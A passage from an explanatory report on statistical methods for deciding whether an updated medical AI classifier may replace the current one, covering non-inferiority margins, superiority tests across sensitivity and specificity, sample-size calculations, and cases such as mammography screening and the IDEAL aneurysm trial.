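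The researchers reported no notable differences between subgroups and described this analysis as exploratory, which is fair because they had not planned to test for such differences. But the Siemens result is not reassuring, because it would clearly fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, even though it would pass a "no detected harm" rule. Siemens images were also a specific concern because they made up only 0.9% of the AI's training data, while Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the national screening programme.

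A maker could require non-inferiority only in subgroups where it has reason to expect harm, such as patients scanned on a machine that was rare in the training data, and collect extra cases from those subgroups. For the other subgroups, it can report the confidence intervals without making them a condition of acceptance. Patients in these other subgroups get less protection, but nearly every good candidate would fail a requirement of non-inferiority in every subgroup, and the main effect would be to keep the current classifier in use.

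### Easy test cases

A non-inferiority test can also pass a bad candidate if the test cases are too easy. Almost any version will detect a large, obvious tumour, so such cases are of little use for comparing two versions.

Suppose a candidate misses an additional 10% of the hard cases compared with the incumbent and does equally well on the easy ones. If 60% of cases in the clinic are hard, sensitivity falls by 6 points, which exceeds a 5-point margin. If only 20% of the cases in the test set are hard, the expected loss is 2 points. In a test on 400 cases with this mix, the candidate would lose about eight and gain none. The lower bound would be about −0.034 with the simple formula, so the candidate would pass. The easy cases shrink the difference, and because they produce no discordant pairs, they also narrow the interval.

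Warren and colleagues show how much the mix of cases can matter. They divided the cancers into those found at the original screening, "interval" cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening, and those found at the next screening. Before arbitration, a woman's cancer counted as detected if either reader, human or AI, recalled her.

| Type of cancer | Number | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
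|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 352 | 100% | 99.1% |
| Interval | 136 | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Found at the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 34.0% |

A test set containing only cancers found at the original screening would have shown almost no difference. Across all 723 cancers, the AI did 9.7 points better, though most of this advantage disappeared after arbitration. Testing only on easy cases, such as those found at the original screening, could also hide a loss. The 100% for human readers results from how the cases were chosen, since a cancer could be found at the original screening only if a human reader recalled the woman.

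Test sets with too many easy cases are common because developers often select sick and healthy people separately. Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues note that studies that do this tend to overstate accuracy, since the sick people may be sicker, and the healthy people healthier, than those a clinic normally sees. They propose a study that recruits ordinary patients from the start and adds extra cases only for an early check. The check can stop the study for poor results but not for good ones, and the final analysis excludes the extra cases. A maker could use archived cases in the same way, to reject weak candidates cheaply before testing the remaining one on ordinary patients.

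### Faulty reference labels

Errors in the reference labels, which are meant to record who really has the condition, can have a similar effect. If the labels were assigned by tossing a coin, any two programs that flag the same number of people would have the same expected sensitivity, even if one were really much better. Hiding a difference in this way would make it harder for the maker to show superiority but easier to show non-inferiority.

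Let *e* be the share of people labelled as having the condition who don't have it. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the software's errors, the change in sensitivity that the study measures will on average be

(1 − *e*) × Δ₁ − *e* × Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the true changes in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose sensitivity has fallen by 6 points and specificity is unchanged. If 20% of the positive labels are wrong, the measured loss is only 4.8 points, just inside a 5-point margin. If specificity has also fallen by 5 points, the measured loss of sensitivity shrinks further, to 3.8 points, because some of the new false alarms now count as detected cases.

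When a condition is rare, a large share of the positive labels can be wrong. Suppose an expert panel labels scans from 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition. The panel recognises all 100 but also labels 1% of the healthy people as sick. These 99 false cases make up about half of the positive labels, so a true 9-point loss of sensitivity would look like a loss of about 4.5 points.

Labelling errors that correlate with either classifier's errors can bias the comparison for or against the candidate. If a clinic follows up only the patients whom the incumbent flags, the cases the incumbent misses may be recorded as healthy. A candidate that detects those cases would then seem to produce false positives. If the same experts label both the training data and the test data, the candidate may learn their mistakes and be scored as correct when it repeats them.

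Biopsies and long follow-up reduce these errors. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer only if pathology confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram. For most of the women without cancer, they required a normal mammogram at a later screening. They replaced women under 68 who had no later mammogram with similar women who had one. They also excluded 44 women whose records were incomplete or contradictory.

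Counting every correctly flagged patient as a detection can overstate the software's performance, because the software may have marked the wrong part of the image. The AI flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. For cancers found at the next screening, the figures were 29% and 15%. In the other flagged women, the marked location was wrong, which could lead a doctor to examine healthy tissue. If doctors rely on the marked location, the maker should count a detection only when the location is correct, or make location a separate endpoint with its own margin.

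## Showing improvement on at least one endpoint

A candidate that is non-inferior on every endpoint may still be no better than the incumbent on any of them. To pass the named-gain rule or "non-inferior with a gain", it must also pass a superiority test. In the invented example with 400 sick and 1,000 healthy people, sensitivity rose by 5 points and specificity fell by 1.5. Dividing each change by its standard error gives test statistics of 2.92 for sensitivity and −1.74 for specificity. With 5-point margins, the candidate is non-inferior on both. Whether 2.92 is high enough to show a gain depends on the maker's plan.

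### An endpoint named in advance

If the plan named sensitivity, the maker compares 2.92 with 1.96, the usual threshold for a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, and the candidate passes. The candidate must also pass the non-inferiority test on specificity, so this is another intersection-union test, and each part can use the full 2.5%. If the plan had named specificity, the candidate would have failed no matter how many more cases it found.

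The maker can also test sensitivity for non-inferiority first and then for superiority, again without a correction. If sensitivity has truly fallen by the margin or more, both claims are false, but the maker can make either one only after passing the non-inferiority test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If sensitivity is unchanged or has fallen by less than the margin, only the superiority claim is false, and the maker passes the superiority test at most 2.5% of the time.

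European drug regulators accepted this reasoning in 2000. Yee's *From Non-Inferiority to Superiority* quotes their advice that the switch "corresponds to a simple closed test procedure". The European Medicines Agency's draft replacement for this advice, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), is stricter about planning. A company that wants to draw both conclusions must state both objectives beforehand and include them in a multiple testing procedure, even if it uses the same confidence interval for both. The draft rarely allows the opposite switch, from a failed superiority trial to a non-inferiority claim, partly because the company would probably choose its margin after seeing the data.

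Ng, a statistician at the FDA, objected that free switching produces more false claims of superiority, even though each trial keeps its 2.5% error rate. A company that expects its drug merely to equal the old one would once have tested only for non-inferiority. Now it can also test for superiority without a statistical penalty. Suppose makers test 100 candidate classifiers, of which 10 are truly more sensitive than the existing one and 90 are equal to it, and the superiority test detects a true gain 80% of the time. Testing only the 10 for superiority yields about eight claims, all correct. Testing all 100 adds about two false claims, so roughly one claim in five is wrong.

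Yuan, Tong and Ng (2011), in *Conditional Type I Error Rate for Superiority Test*, propose a stricter error rate for the second test:

α₂ = α × Φ(ε/SE − 1.96)

Here α is 2.5%, SE is the standard error and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The Φ term is the chance that a candidate with no true change passes the non-inferiority test. If that chance is 80%, the superiority test must use a significance level of 2.0% instead of 2.5%. In the main example the chance is 83% for sensitivity, and the superiority threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.04.

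The correction does little to address Ng's complaint. Among the 90 unchanged candidates, it would reduce the expected number of false claims from 2.25 to about 1.8. Most of the problem comes from testing so many candidates that nobody expected to be better, and requiring makers to state the purpose of each change would do more to prevent such tests. These errors also matter more for advertising than for patients, because a candidate that equals the incumbent is just as accurate.

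### Letting any endpoint supply the gain

An improvement on either endpoint satisfies "non-inferior with a gain", so there are two chances of a false positive. If neither endpoint has changed and both superiority tests use a threshold of 1.96, at least one will show a false improvement 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.975²). A test of the claim "at least one endpoint is better" is called a union-intersection test, and it needs a correction for multiple testing. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides the error rate by the number of endpoints. With two endpoints, each test uses 1.25%, and the threshold rises to 2.24. With ten, it rises to 2.81.

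Tamhane and Logan (2004) combined this with the non-inferiority tests. Let *T*ₖ be the observed change on endpoint *k* divided by its standard error, and *c*ₖ the margin divided by the same standard error. The candidate passes if

*T*ₖ + *c*ₖ > 1.96 for every endpoint, and

*T*ₖ > *d* for at least one endpoint.

Setting the two thresholds requires finding the unacceptable candidates most likely to pass, which statisticians call the least favourable cases. One such candidate has lost exactly the margin on one endpoint but improved so much on all the others that it is certain to show a gain. Whether it passes therefore depends only on the non-inferiority test for the endpoint that got worse. That test alone must keep the error rate at 2.5%, so its threshold can't be below 1.96.

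The other least favourable candidate is exactly equal to the incumbent on every endpoint. It can pass only through a lucky result on some endpoint, and *d* must keep the chance of this at 2.5%. The Bonferroni value of 2.24 is slightly too strict because it doesn't account for the non-inferiority tests. In the main example, this candidate has a 17% chance of failing the non-inferiority test on sensitivity. It is then rejected even if it shows a false improvement on specificity, so Bonferroni corrects for some false improvements that could not have led to acceptance.

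### The threshold for sensitivity and specificity

For sensitivity and specificity, *d* has a simple formula, because the two estimates come from different patients and are therefore independent. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the chances that an unchanged candidate fails the non-inferiority tests on sensitivity and specificity:

*a*ₖ = Φ(1.96 − *c*ₖ)

Write *x* for Φ(*d*). An unchanged candidate passes both non-inferiority tests with probability (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). It passes both without either statistic exceeding *d* with probability (*x* − *a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂). The difference is the chance of a false success, which should equal α:

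(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) − (*x* − *a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂) = α

With *s* = *a*₁ + *a*₂, this becomes *x*² − *sx* + *s* − 1 + α = 0, and the solution needed is

*x* = [*s* + √((2 − *s*)² − 4α)] / 2

In the main example, *c*₁ is 0.05/0.0171, or 2.92, for sensitivity, and *c*₂ is 5.78 for specificity. These values give *a*₁ = 0.169, *a*₂ = 0.0001 and *x* = 0.9862, so *d* is about 2.20. The sensitivity statistic is also 2.92, but only because the observed gain happens to equal the margin. Since this statistic is well above *d*, the candidate passes without its maker having named an endpoint.

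Lowering the threshold from 2.24 to 2.20 only slightly reduces the observed gain in sensitivity the maker would need, from about 3.84 points to about 3.78. The reduction grows as the margins shrink, as the table shows for the same study.

| Margin on both endpoints | Unchanged candidate fails on sensitivity | Unchanged candidate fails on specificity | Superiority threshold *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
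| 10 points | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% | 2.24 |
| 5 points | 17% | less than 0.1% | 2.20 |
| 3 points | 58% | 7% | 2.08 |
| 2 points | 79% | 36% | 1.87 |

With 2-point margins, the threshold falls below 1.96, the value for a single endpoint chosen in advance. This happens whenever *a*₁ and *a*₂ add up to more than 0.975, which means the study is far too small for its margins. With still smaller margins, the formula has no solution, because an unchanged candidate would pass both non-inferiority tests less than 2.5% of the time and the calculation would require no gain.

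The formula also works when a minimum gain is required. If sensitivity has to rise by more than 1 point, the maker subtracts 1 point from the observed change before dividing by the standard error, and adds 1 point to the margin when calculating *c*. If specificity has the same minimum, the threshold becomes 2.23 and the sensitivity statistic falls to 2.33, so the candidate still passes. With a minimum of 2 points, the statistic would be 1.75 and the candidate would fail.

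Subgroup endpoints usually violate the assumption of independence. For example, overall sensitivity and sensitivity among women are calculated partly from the same patients, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. The maker can then use Bonferroni's threshold, which is valid for any correlation, or find *d* by simulation.

### Should the margin affect the superiority result?

Röhmel, Gerlinger and colleagues (2006), in *On Testing Simultaneously Non‐inferiority in Two Multiple Primary Endpoints*, saw no good reason why evidence of superiority should depend on the non-inferiority margins. They were planning a placebo-controlled trial of a drug for pain, in which patients could also take an ordinary painkiller as needed. The drug might reduce pain or reduce the use of the painkiller, but neither gain should come at the expense of the other. This resembles the trade-off between sensitivity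 and specificity.

The thresholds above illustrate their complaint. Suppose the sensitivity statistic is 2.22 and specificity is unchanged. With 5-point margins the candidate passes, because 2.22 is above 2.20. With 10-point margins the threshold is nearly 2.24 and the same candidate fails, even though wider margins are meant to be more lenient. Röhmel and colleagues add that experts often disagree about margins, whereas everyone agrees that superiority means better than zero. Two experts could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether the new treatment is better on any endpoint.

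They propose three steps, each at the full 2.5%:

1. Show non-inferiority on both endpoints.
2. Show superiority with a test of both endpoints together that does not involve the margins.
3. Show superiority on at least one endpoint with an ordinary test of that endpoint.

For the second step, Röhmel and colleagues prefer one of two tests. Holm's procedure first compares the larger test statistic with Bonferroni's threshold. Läuter's test puts the changes on the two endpoints on a common scale and adds them, so it works best when both improve by similar amounts. They recommend Holm's procedure if the endpoints are positively correlated and the standardised effects differ considerably.

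A classifier's endpoints often move in opposite directions, which is a strong argument against summing their test statistics. In the main example, adding the two statistics and dividing by √2 gives 0.84, far below 1.96, because the loss of specificity cancels much of the gain in sensitivity. The candidate easily passes with Holm's procedure. A sum is sensible only if the decision-makers want gains and losses to offset each other, and net benefit offsets them using weights that reflect harm.

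Logan and Tamhane (2008) defended the lower threshold. They argued that the threshold can take account of the non-inferiority test, because a treatment must pass that test before it is tested for superiority. This is correct if the only question is whether to accept the candidate, because the 2.5% limit applies to the whole decision, which includes the margins.

The argument is weaker when the maker also wants to claim that sensitivity has improved. With 2-point margins, a statistic of 1.9 would count as a gain even though the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity included zero. For two endpoints in a study of reasonable size, the simplest choice is a critical value of 2.24 whatever the margins. In the main example, this raises the required observed gain in sensitivity by only about 0.06 points, and whether the result counts as an improvement no longer depends on the margin.

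### The 2008 example

Logan and Tamhane applied their method to a trial that Röhmel and colleagues had also analysed, with 442 treated patients, 211 controls and two endpoints. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report the figures in *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority*. The non-inferiority statistics were 3.945 and 2.990, both above 1.96. The larger superiority statistic, 2.653, exceeded both thresholds that Logan and Tamhane compared it with: 2.114, which accounts for the non-inferiority tests, and 2.220, which does not.

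The threshold of 2.220 seems to be right, but Chen and colleagues seem to describe it incorrectly. They call it the upper 0.0215 point of the normal distribution, but that point is about 2.02. The threshold is lower than Bonferroni's 2.241 for two endpoints, probably because it accounts for the endpoints' correlation of 0.43. The larger of two normal statistics with that correlation exceeds 2.22 almost exactly 2.5% of the time. A similar calculation that includes the non-inferiority tests gives about 2.12, close to the printed 2.114.

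The outcome is the same under all of these thresholds, because 2.653 exceeds each of them. Röhmel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Läuter's test, but by a smaller margin, with a statistic of 2.04 against a threshold of 1.96.

### Tests that pool the evidence for a gain

The combined test uses only the largest gain. Bloch and colleagues (2001) and Perlman and Wu (2004) kept the non-inferiority tests but pooled the evidence for superiority across endpoints.

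Bloch and colleagues used Hotelling's *T*², which measures how far the observed changes lie from zero. For independent endpoints, it is the sum of the squared statistics. They set its threshold by bootstrapping, repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data. Because squaring removes the sign, a loss on an endpoint counts as evidence that the candidate is better. In the main example, specificity fell, and *T*² is 2.92² + 1.74², or about 11.5. If specificity had stayed the same, *T*² would have been only 8.5.

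Statisticians call such a test non-monotone, because a better result can turn a pass into a failure. This can happen even when both endpoints improve, if they are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, statistics of 2.5 and 0 give a *T*² of 8.3. Statistics of 2.6 and 1.5 are better on both endpoints but give only 6.8.

Tamhane and Logan found that the test of Bloch and colleagues does not keep false positives to the intended rate, because the test is non-monotone. The rate is acceptable when the two treatments perform equally, and in simulations of that case Chen and colleagues found rates between 0.032 and 0.044 at a nominal 0.05. But the rate rises when the new treatment is worse by less than the margin, and it can rise further when the margin is wide. If a candidate in the main example had the incumbent's sensitivity but its true specificity were 2 points lower, it would pass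 about a third of the time at a *T*² threshold that lets an unchanged candidate pass 2.5% of the time.

Perlman and Wu avoided the problem by counting only gains. Their statistic measures how far the result lies from the region where no endpoint has improved. For independent sensitivity and specificity, it is the sum of the squares of only the positive statistics. An unchanged candidate has a gain on exactly one endpoint half the time and on both a quarter of the time, which gives a threshold of about 5.5. The main example scores 8.5 and passes. A gain on only one endpoint has to reach about 2.35 standard errors to pass, which is more than the combined test requires. But two gains of 1.7 standard errors also pass, and the combined test would miss them.

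The next table gives the power that Chen and colleagues report for the three tests in simulated trials with 100 patients per group. The gains are in standard deviations, and the margin on each endpoint was half a standard deviation.

| True gains | Correlation | Tamhane and Logan | Perlman and Wu | Bloch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0 | 0 | 0.683 | 0.670 | 0.489 |
| 0.66 and 0 | 0 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.862 |
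| 0.33 and 0.33 | 0 | 0.777 | 0.845 | 0.849 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.710 | 0.690 | 0.364 |
| 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.735 | 0.746 |

The combined test does slightly better when one endpoint improves, and Perlman and Wu's test does better when both improve. A maker who expects a new model to raise both sensitivity and specificity might prefer Perlman and Wu's test. However, if each endpoint gains 1.7 standard errors, the maker can't tell which one improved, because neither gain would pass even an uncorrected test. Bloch and colleagues' test is very slightly better in two rows, but that doesn't make up for its false positives.

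### One error rate for every test

Chen and colleagues use a single adjusted error rate for all the non-inferiority and superiority tests. With *m* endpoints, this rate lies between α/*m* and α, depending on the margins and the correlations. They look for the highest rate that keeps the chance of a false success at α in both least favourable cases. Compared with the combined test, their method makes superiority easier to show and non-inferiority harder.

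In the main example, that would barely make superiority easier to show, and it would lose precision on specificity, the endpoint that got worse. The adjusted rate would be about 1.4%, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.19 for every test. The superiority threshold would fall only from 2.20 to 2.19, while the non-inferiority threshold would rise from 1.96 to 2.19. The lower bound for specificity would move from −0.032 to −0.034, and the candidate would still pass with 5-point margins.

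Chen and colleagues report much higher power for their test than for the other methods, but most of the difference appears to come from comparing tests at different error rates. With two independent gains of 0.33 and a margin of 0.5, they give a power of 0.915 for their test and 0.777 for Tamhane and Logan's. They say they used a one-sided error rate of 5%, but a direct calculation for Tamhane and Logan's test gives about 0.88 at that rate and about 0.79 at 2.5%. The 0.777 therefore appears to have been calculated at 2.5%, which allows half as many false positives.

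Their analysis of the 2008 example also has a problem. Their adjusted rate of 0.0243, with a threshold of 1.976, satisfies their condition for a treatment that has lost the full margin on one endpoint, but not their condition for a treatment that has changed nothing. For the unchanged treatment, their formula gives about 0.037, above the permitted 0.025, and the actual chance of a false success would be about 3.3%. A rate of about 0.017, with a threshold near 2.12, would satisfy both conditions. The treatment would still pass, because its larger superiority statistic is 2.54 in their calculation, which does not pool the two groups' variances.

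They also present the resulting confidence bounds as both correct in 97.5% of studies. But with an error rate of 2.43% for each bound and a correlation of 0.43, at least one would be wrong in about 4.5% of studies. A maker who needs joint bounds can get them more simply by using an error rate of 1.25% for each.

### Saying which endpoint improved

Accepting the candidate requires only that at least one endpoint has improved, but to tell hospitals that the new version finds more occlusions, the maker needs evidence about sensitivity in particular. A closed testing procedure provides this evidence while limiting the chance of any false claim to 2.5%. To claim a gain on sensitivity, the maker must reject the hypothesis that sensitivity has not improved and every joint hypothesis that includes it. With two endpoints, the only joint hypothesis is that neither has improved.

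After both non-inferiority tests, the maker compares the larger statistic with 2.24, or with 2.20 if the plan uses the adjusted threshold. If the statistic exceeds the threshold, the maker can claim an improvement on that endpoint and then compare the other statistic with 1.96. In the main example, the maker can claim that sensitivity improved, with a statistic of 2.92, but not specificity, with a statistic of −1.74.

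The second comparison needs a threshold of at least 1.96, whatever the margins. The least favourable case is a candidate with a very large gain on the endpoint already claimed and no change on the other. That gain guarantees the candidate will pass the non-inferiority test on the claimed endpoint, so the test no longer removes any false successes on the other.

Holm's procedure works the same way with more endpoints. The maker ranks the statistics from largest to smallest, divides the error rate at each step by the number of endpoints remaining, and stops at the first failure. Chen and colleagues give data from an asthma trial that compared a new drug (34 patients) with a control (35 patients) on four endpoints. With margins of a fifth of a standard deviation, the drug was non-inferior on all four. The thresholds below are slightly higher than those from the normal distribution because the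 trial was small.

| Endpoint | Superiority statistic | Holm's threshold | Claim a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air breathed out in one second | 3.00 | 2.57 | yes |
| Peak breathing-out rate | 2.77 | 2.46 | yes |
| Symptom score | 2.25 | 2.29 | no |
| Use of other medication | 2.14 | not reached | no |

Each of the last two statistics would have passed if the researchers had named only that endpoint in advance. A maker with clear priorities can use this by fixing the order of the tests beforehand instead of ranking the results. It might test sensitivity first at the full 2.5%, then test specificity, also at 2.5%, only if sensitivity passes. This gives sensitivity the lower threshold of 1.96, but if sensitivity fails its test, the maker can't claim even a large gain in specificity. A fixed order suits a model retrained to find more disease, while Holm's procedure suits routine retraining in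 which any endpoint might improve.

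## How many patients the test needs

A good candidate can fail any of these tests if the study is too small. The number of patients needed depends on the margin, the true change in performance, and how often the two versions disagree.

### A formula for paired tests

Let ψ be the discordance rate, the share of a group for whom only one version is right. As before, Δ is the true change on the endpoint and ε is the margin. With *n* patients, the standard error of the observed change is about √((ψ − Δ²)/*n*). The candidate passes if the observed change is at least 1.96 standard errors above −ε. To have a 90% chance of this, the true change must be another 1.28 standard errors higher, so Δ + ε has to equal 3.24 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

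*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (ψ − Δ²) / (Δ + ε)²

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28.

Suppose the two versions are equally good. If they differ on 10% of people with the condition and the margin on sensitivity is 5 percentage points, the study needs 421 people with the condition. If they differ on 8% of people without the condition and the margin on specificity is 3 percentage points, it needs 934 people without the condition. The next table shows how the number needed to test sensitivity changes with the assumptions.

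| Discordance rate | True change, in points | Margin, in points | People with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5 | 421 |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 211 |
| 21% | 0 | 5 | 888 |
| 10% | −1 | 5 | 657 |
| 10% | +1 | 5 | 292 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.5 | 1,682 |

Two versions with 88% sensitivity would have a discordance rate of 21% if their mistakes were unrelated. Pairing would then not reduce the standard error, and a study with separate patients for each version would need 888 per version, or 1,776 in all. Retrained versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so paired studies can be much smaller.

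The formula slightly underestimates the number of patients needed. Tango's score test, the better choice for the analysis, would need about 462 people with the condition and 993 without. The formula also assumes one scan per patient. According to *Power and sample size requirements for non-inferiority*, when results come in clusters, such as several scans from each patient, power depends mainly on the number of clusters and much less on their size. Scanning each patient more often therefore does little to make up for a shortage of patients.

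### The chance of passing both tests

With 421 people who have the condition and 934 who don't, each test has 90% power. The two groups contain different people, so the results are independent, and the chance of passing both tests is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For a 90% chance of passing both, each test needs about 94.9% power, the square root of 0.9. That requires about 517 people with the condition and 1,148 without.

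In *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, Shan, Amei and Young (2015) multiply the error rates in the same way, choosing rates for the two tests whose product is 5%. Each test can then have an error rate of about 22%, which would roughly halve the size of the study. However, any relaxation of the individual tests lets a candidate that has lost the full margin on one endpoint pass too often, in this case up to 22% of the time.

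### How many people to enrol

When a study recruits ordinary patients, the prevalence determines how many of them have the condition. If the prevalence is 12%, the study must enrol about 4,309 people to find 517 with the condition, but only about 1,305 to find 1,148 without it. It has to enrol the larger number to meet both targets, so it will include about 3,790 people without the condition, more than three times as many as the specificity test needs.

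Stark and colleagues avoid this waste by dividing the power unequally between the endpoints. With so many healthy people, the specificity test is almost certain to pass, so 90% power for the sensitivity test is enough to give a joint power of 90%. This requires 421 people with the condition and a total enrolment of about 3,509, which is 800 fewer patients than an equal division would require.

At 1% prevalence, the same study would need about 42,100 people. A maker with an archive of labelled scans could instead select the required number of sick and healthy people from it, but Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues warn that this tends to overstate accuracy.

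### Proving a gain

For a superiority test, the margin in the formula is zero. If sensitivity truly rises by 3 points and the discordance rate is 10%, detecting the gain with 90% power takes about 1,157 people with the condition. Showing that the same candidate is non-inferior with a 5-point margin takes 163. The superiority requirement therefore often determines the size of the whole study. At 12% prevalence, a study must enroll about 9,640 people to include 1,157 with the condition.

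The number of patients needed rises steeply as the gain shrinks. Proving a 5-point gain takes 410 people with the condition, and proving a 2-point gain takes 2,617. Stricter rules also increase the number. If a gain on either endpoint is enough and the threshold is 2.24, proving the 3-point gain in sensitivity takes 1,367 people. If the rule requires a gain of more than 1 point, it takes 2,604.

Assuming a large gain lowers the calculated number of patients, so the assumption needs good evidence. The trial *Study of Bladder Cancer Detection in Standard White Light Versus AI-Supported Endoscopy-02* tested AI-supported examination of the bladder for non-inferiority with a 5-point margin. Its calculation called for only 64 patients, 32 in each group, because the researchers assumed a sensitivity of 90% with AI, based on preclinical testing, and 71% without it. The corresponding formula for separate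 groups gives the same 32 at a one-sided error rate of 5%. If the AI were only as sensitive as the ordinary examination, the trial would need about 1,000 patients with cancer in each group. With 32 in each group, such an AI would have about an 11% chance of passing.

### The IDEAL trial

*Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the IDEAL trial in China, which tests sensitivity for superiority and specificity for non-inferiority. Radiologists first check each head CT scan for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) without help, and then software suggests places they may have missed. The suggestions come from a real AI model for a randomly chosen half of the patients and from a sham model for the rest. In earlier testing, the sham model detected aneurysms in only 2% of the patients who had them but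 raised about as many false alarms as the real one. The radiologists aren't told which model they are using.

The trial therefore measures the benefit of having AI rather than the effect of replacing one version with another. But its sample-size calculation would be much the same for a new version tested on separate patients. The researchers assumed that real AI would raise the radiologists' sensitivity from 65% to 75% and lower their specificity from 90% to 88%. They set a 5-point margin on specificity, a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and a prevalence of 12%, and allowed for a 5% dropout rate.

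| | First calculation | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an aneurysm | 694 | 774 |
| Patients without | 5,090 | 5,676 |
| Total | 5,784 | 6,450 |
| Power for sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.841 |
| Power for specificity | 0.928 | 0.951 |
| Joint power | 0.742 | 0.800 |

The researchers first calculated a sample size that gave the sensitivity test 80% power. This left the joint power too low, so they increased the total number of patients until the product of the tests' powers reached 0.80.

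The researchers expected specificity to fall by 2 points, which used up 2 of the 5 points in the margin, so the specificity test alone needed 3,596 patients without an aneurysm. Had they expected no loss, about 1,200 would have been enough. The first total would still have been 5,784, because the sensitivity test determined it, but the specificity test would have been almost certain to pass. The joint power would then already have been about 0.80, and the total would not have had to rise to 6,450.

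Using separate groups of patients also greatly increases the number needed. If two versions of a program with sensitivities of 65% and 75% read the same scans and differed on 20% of the patients with aneurysms, the sensitivity test would need about 150 patients with aneurysms for 80% power. IDEAL can't easily use this paired design because it also follows patients' treatment and health for a year, and each patient can be treated only once.

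The sham model may make the real one look slightly better than it is. In *Development and validation of a sham AI model*, radiologists' sensitivity and specificity were both 2.6 points lower with sham suggestions than without any (95% interval 1.4 to 3.8). This difference met the study's non-inferiority criterion, but its interval excludes zero. If the same happens in IDEAL, both endpoints will be easier to meet than against unaided radiologists. IDEAL was due to finish recruiting in May 2025, but its registry entry, Jinling Hospital's *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, still listed it as recruiting in May 2026.

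### Correcting the size during the study

The discordance rate and the prevalence are often guesses. Stark and colleagues propose checking them partway through the study and recalculating the sample size. The check is blinded, meaning the statistician sees how many patients have the condition and how often the two tests disagree, but not which test was right more often.

A study comparing two kinds of scan for pancreatic cancer illustrates this. The newer scan was expected to raise sensitivity from 81% to 90% and specificity from 66% to 80%. The initial calculation uses the lowest discordance rates that these changes allow, 9% among people with cancer and 14% among people without it, which would mean that the older scan is never right when the newer one is wrong. This gives a sample size of 133 patients. At the check, the discordance rate among people with cancer is 11% instead of 9%, and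 the prevalence is 44% instead of 47%. The required size rises to 200, mostly because of the higher discordance rate.

Blinding prevents the researchers from extending the study just because the new test is narrowly failing. In simulations, the method kept the power close to the intended 80% and did not raise the error rate. However, the reported simulations of the error rate used a new test that equalled the old one on both endpoints. Such a test would have to appear superior on both by chance, which is less likely than on one. The simulations are therefore less convincing than the argument from blinding, because they don't cover the hardest case, in which only one endpoint has failed to improve.

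### Labelling only the disagreements

With stored scans, the main cost is usually paying experts to decide which patients have the condition. Much of this work doesn't help compare two versions of a classifier, because scans on which the versions agree don't affect the difference in accuracy.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this in two steps. First, both versions run on unlabelled cases. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of cases on which the versions disagree, so if that share is clearly below the tolerated loss, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, experts label a random sample of the disagreements until a confidence interval shows whether the loss in accuracy is within the tolerated limit. The developers can check the interval as often as they like without making it invalid.

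Balachandran tested the method on text, documents and everyday images, allowing accuracy to fall by up to 1 percentage point. Of 1,672 tests of acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels. In the 163 tests where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled cases whether or not the versions disagreed. The method raised an alarm in 651 of 660 tests of updates that had lowered accuracy by at least 2 points.

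Medical updates will probably pass without labels less often than Balachandran's updates. Most of those changed only the final layer of a model, and the typical harmless one altered at most 0.05% of the answers. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) describes an update by the device maker Medtronic to a classifier that checks heart recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, or 7%, so labelling only those still avoided 93% of the labelling.

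Testing sensitivity and specificity requires more information than testing accuracy. The change in sensitivity also depends on the number of people with the condition, some of whom are among the unlabelled cases where the two classifiers agree. Musgrove and colleagues assumed that 61.5% of the recordings showed atrial fibrillation, as in an earlier study. In their simulations, the confidence intervals became unreliable when the true share was much higher.

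They also took the old version's sensitivity and specificity from the earlier study. With those figures, specificity rose from 72.7% to 87.5%. When experts labelled every recording in a second dataset, from different patients, it rose only from 81.4% to 88.9%. The estimated improvement therefore fell by about half, from 14.8 points to 7.5, although Musgrove and colleagues emphasise that the two estimates for the new version are close. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain the fall. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 4,302 recordings came from only 771 patients and the calculation treats them as independent.

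Some other common measures have the same problem. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) show in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* that the difference in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, also depends on the number of people with the condition. Even that number may not be enough to show which version has the better F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. After they labelled all the disagreements in their main set of comparisons, either version could still be ahead on F1 by at least 0.01 in about a fifth of pairs. Knowing how many cases were actually positive reduced this to about a tenth.

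### When the condition is rare

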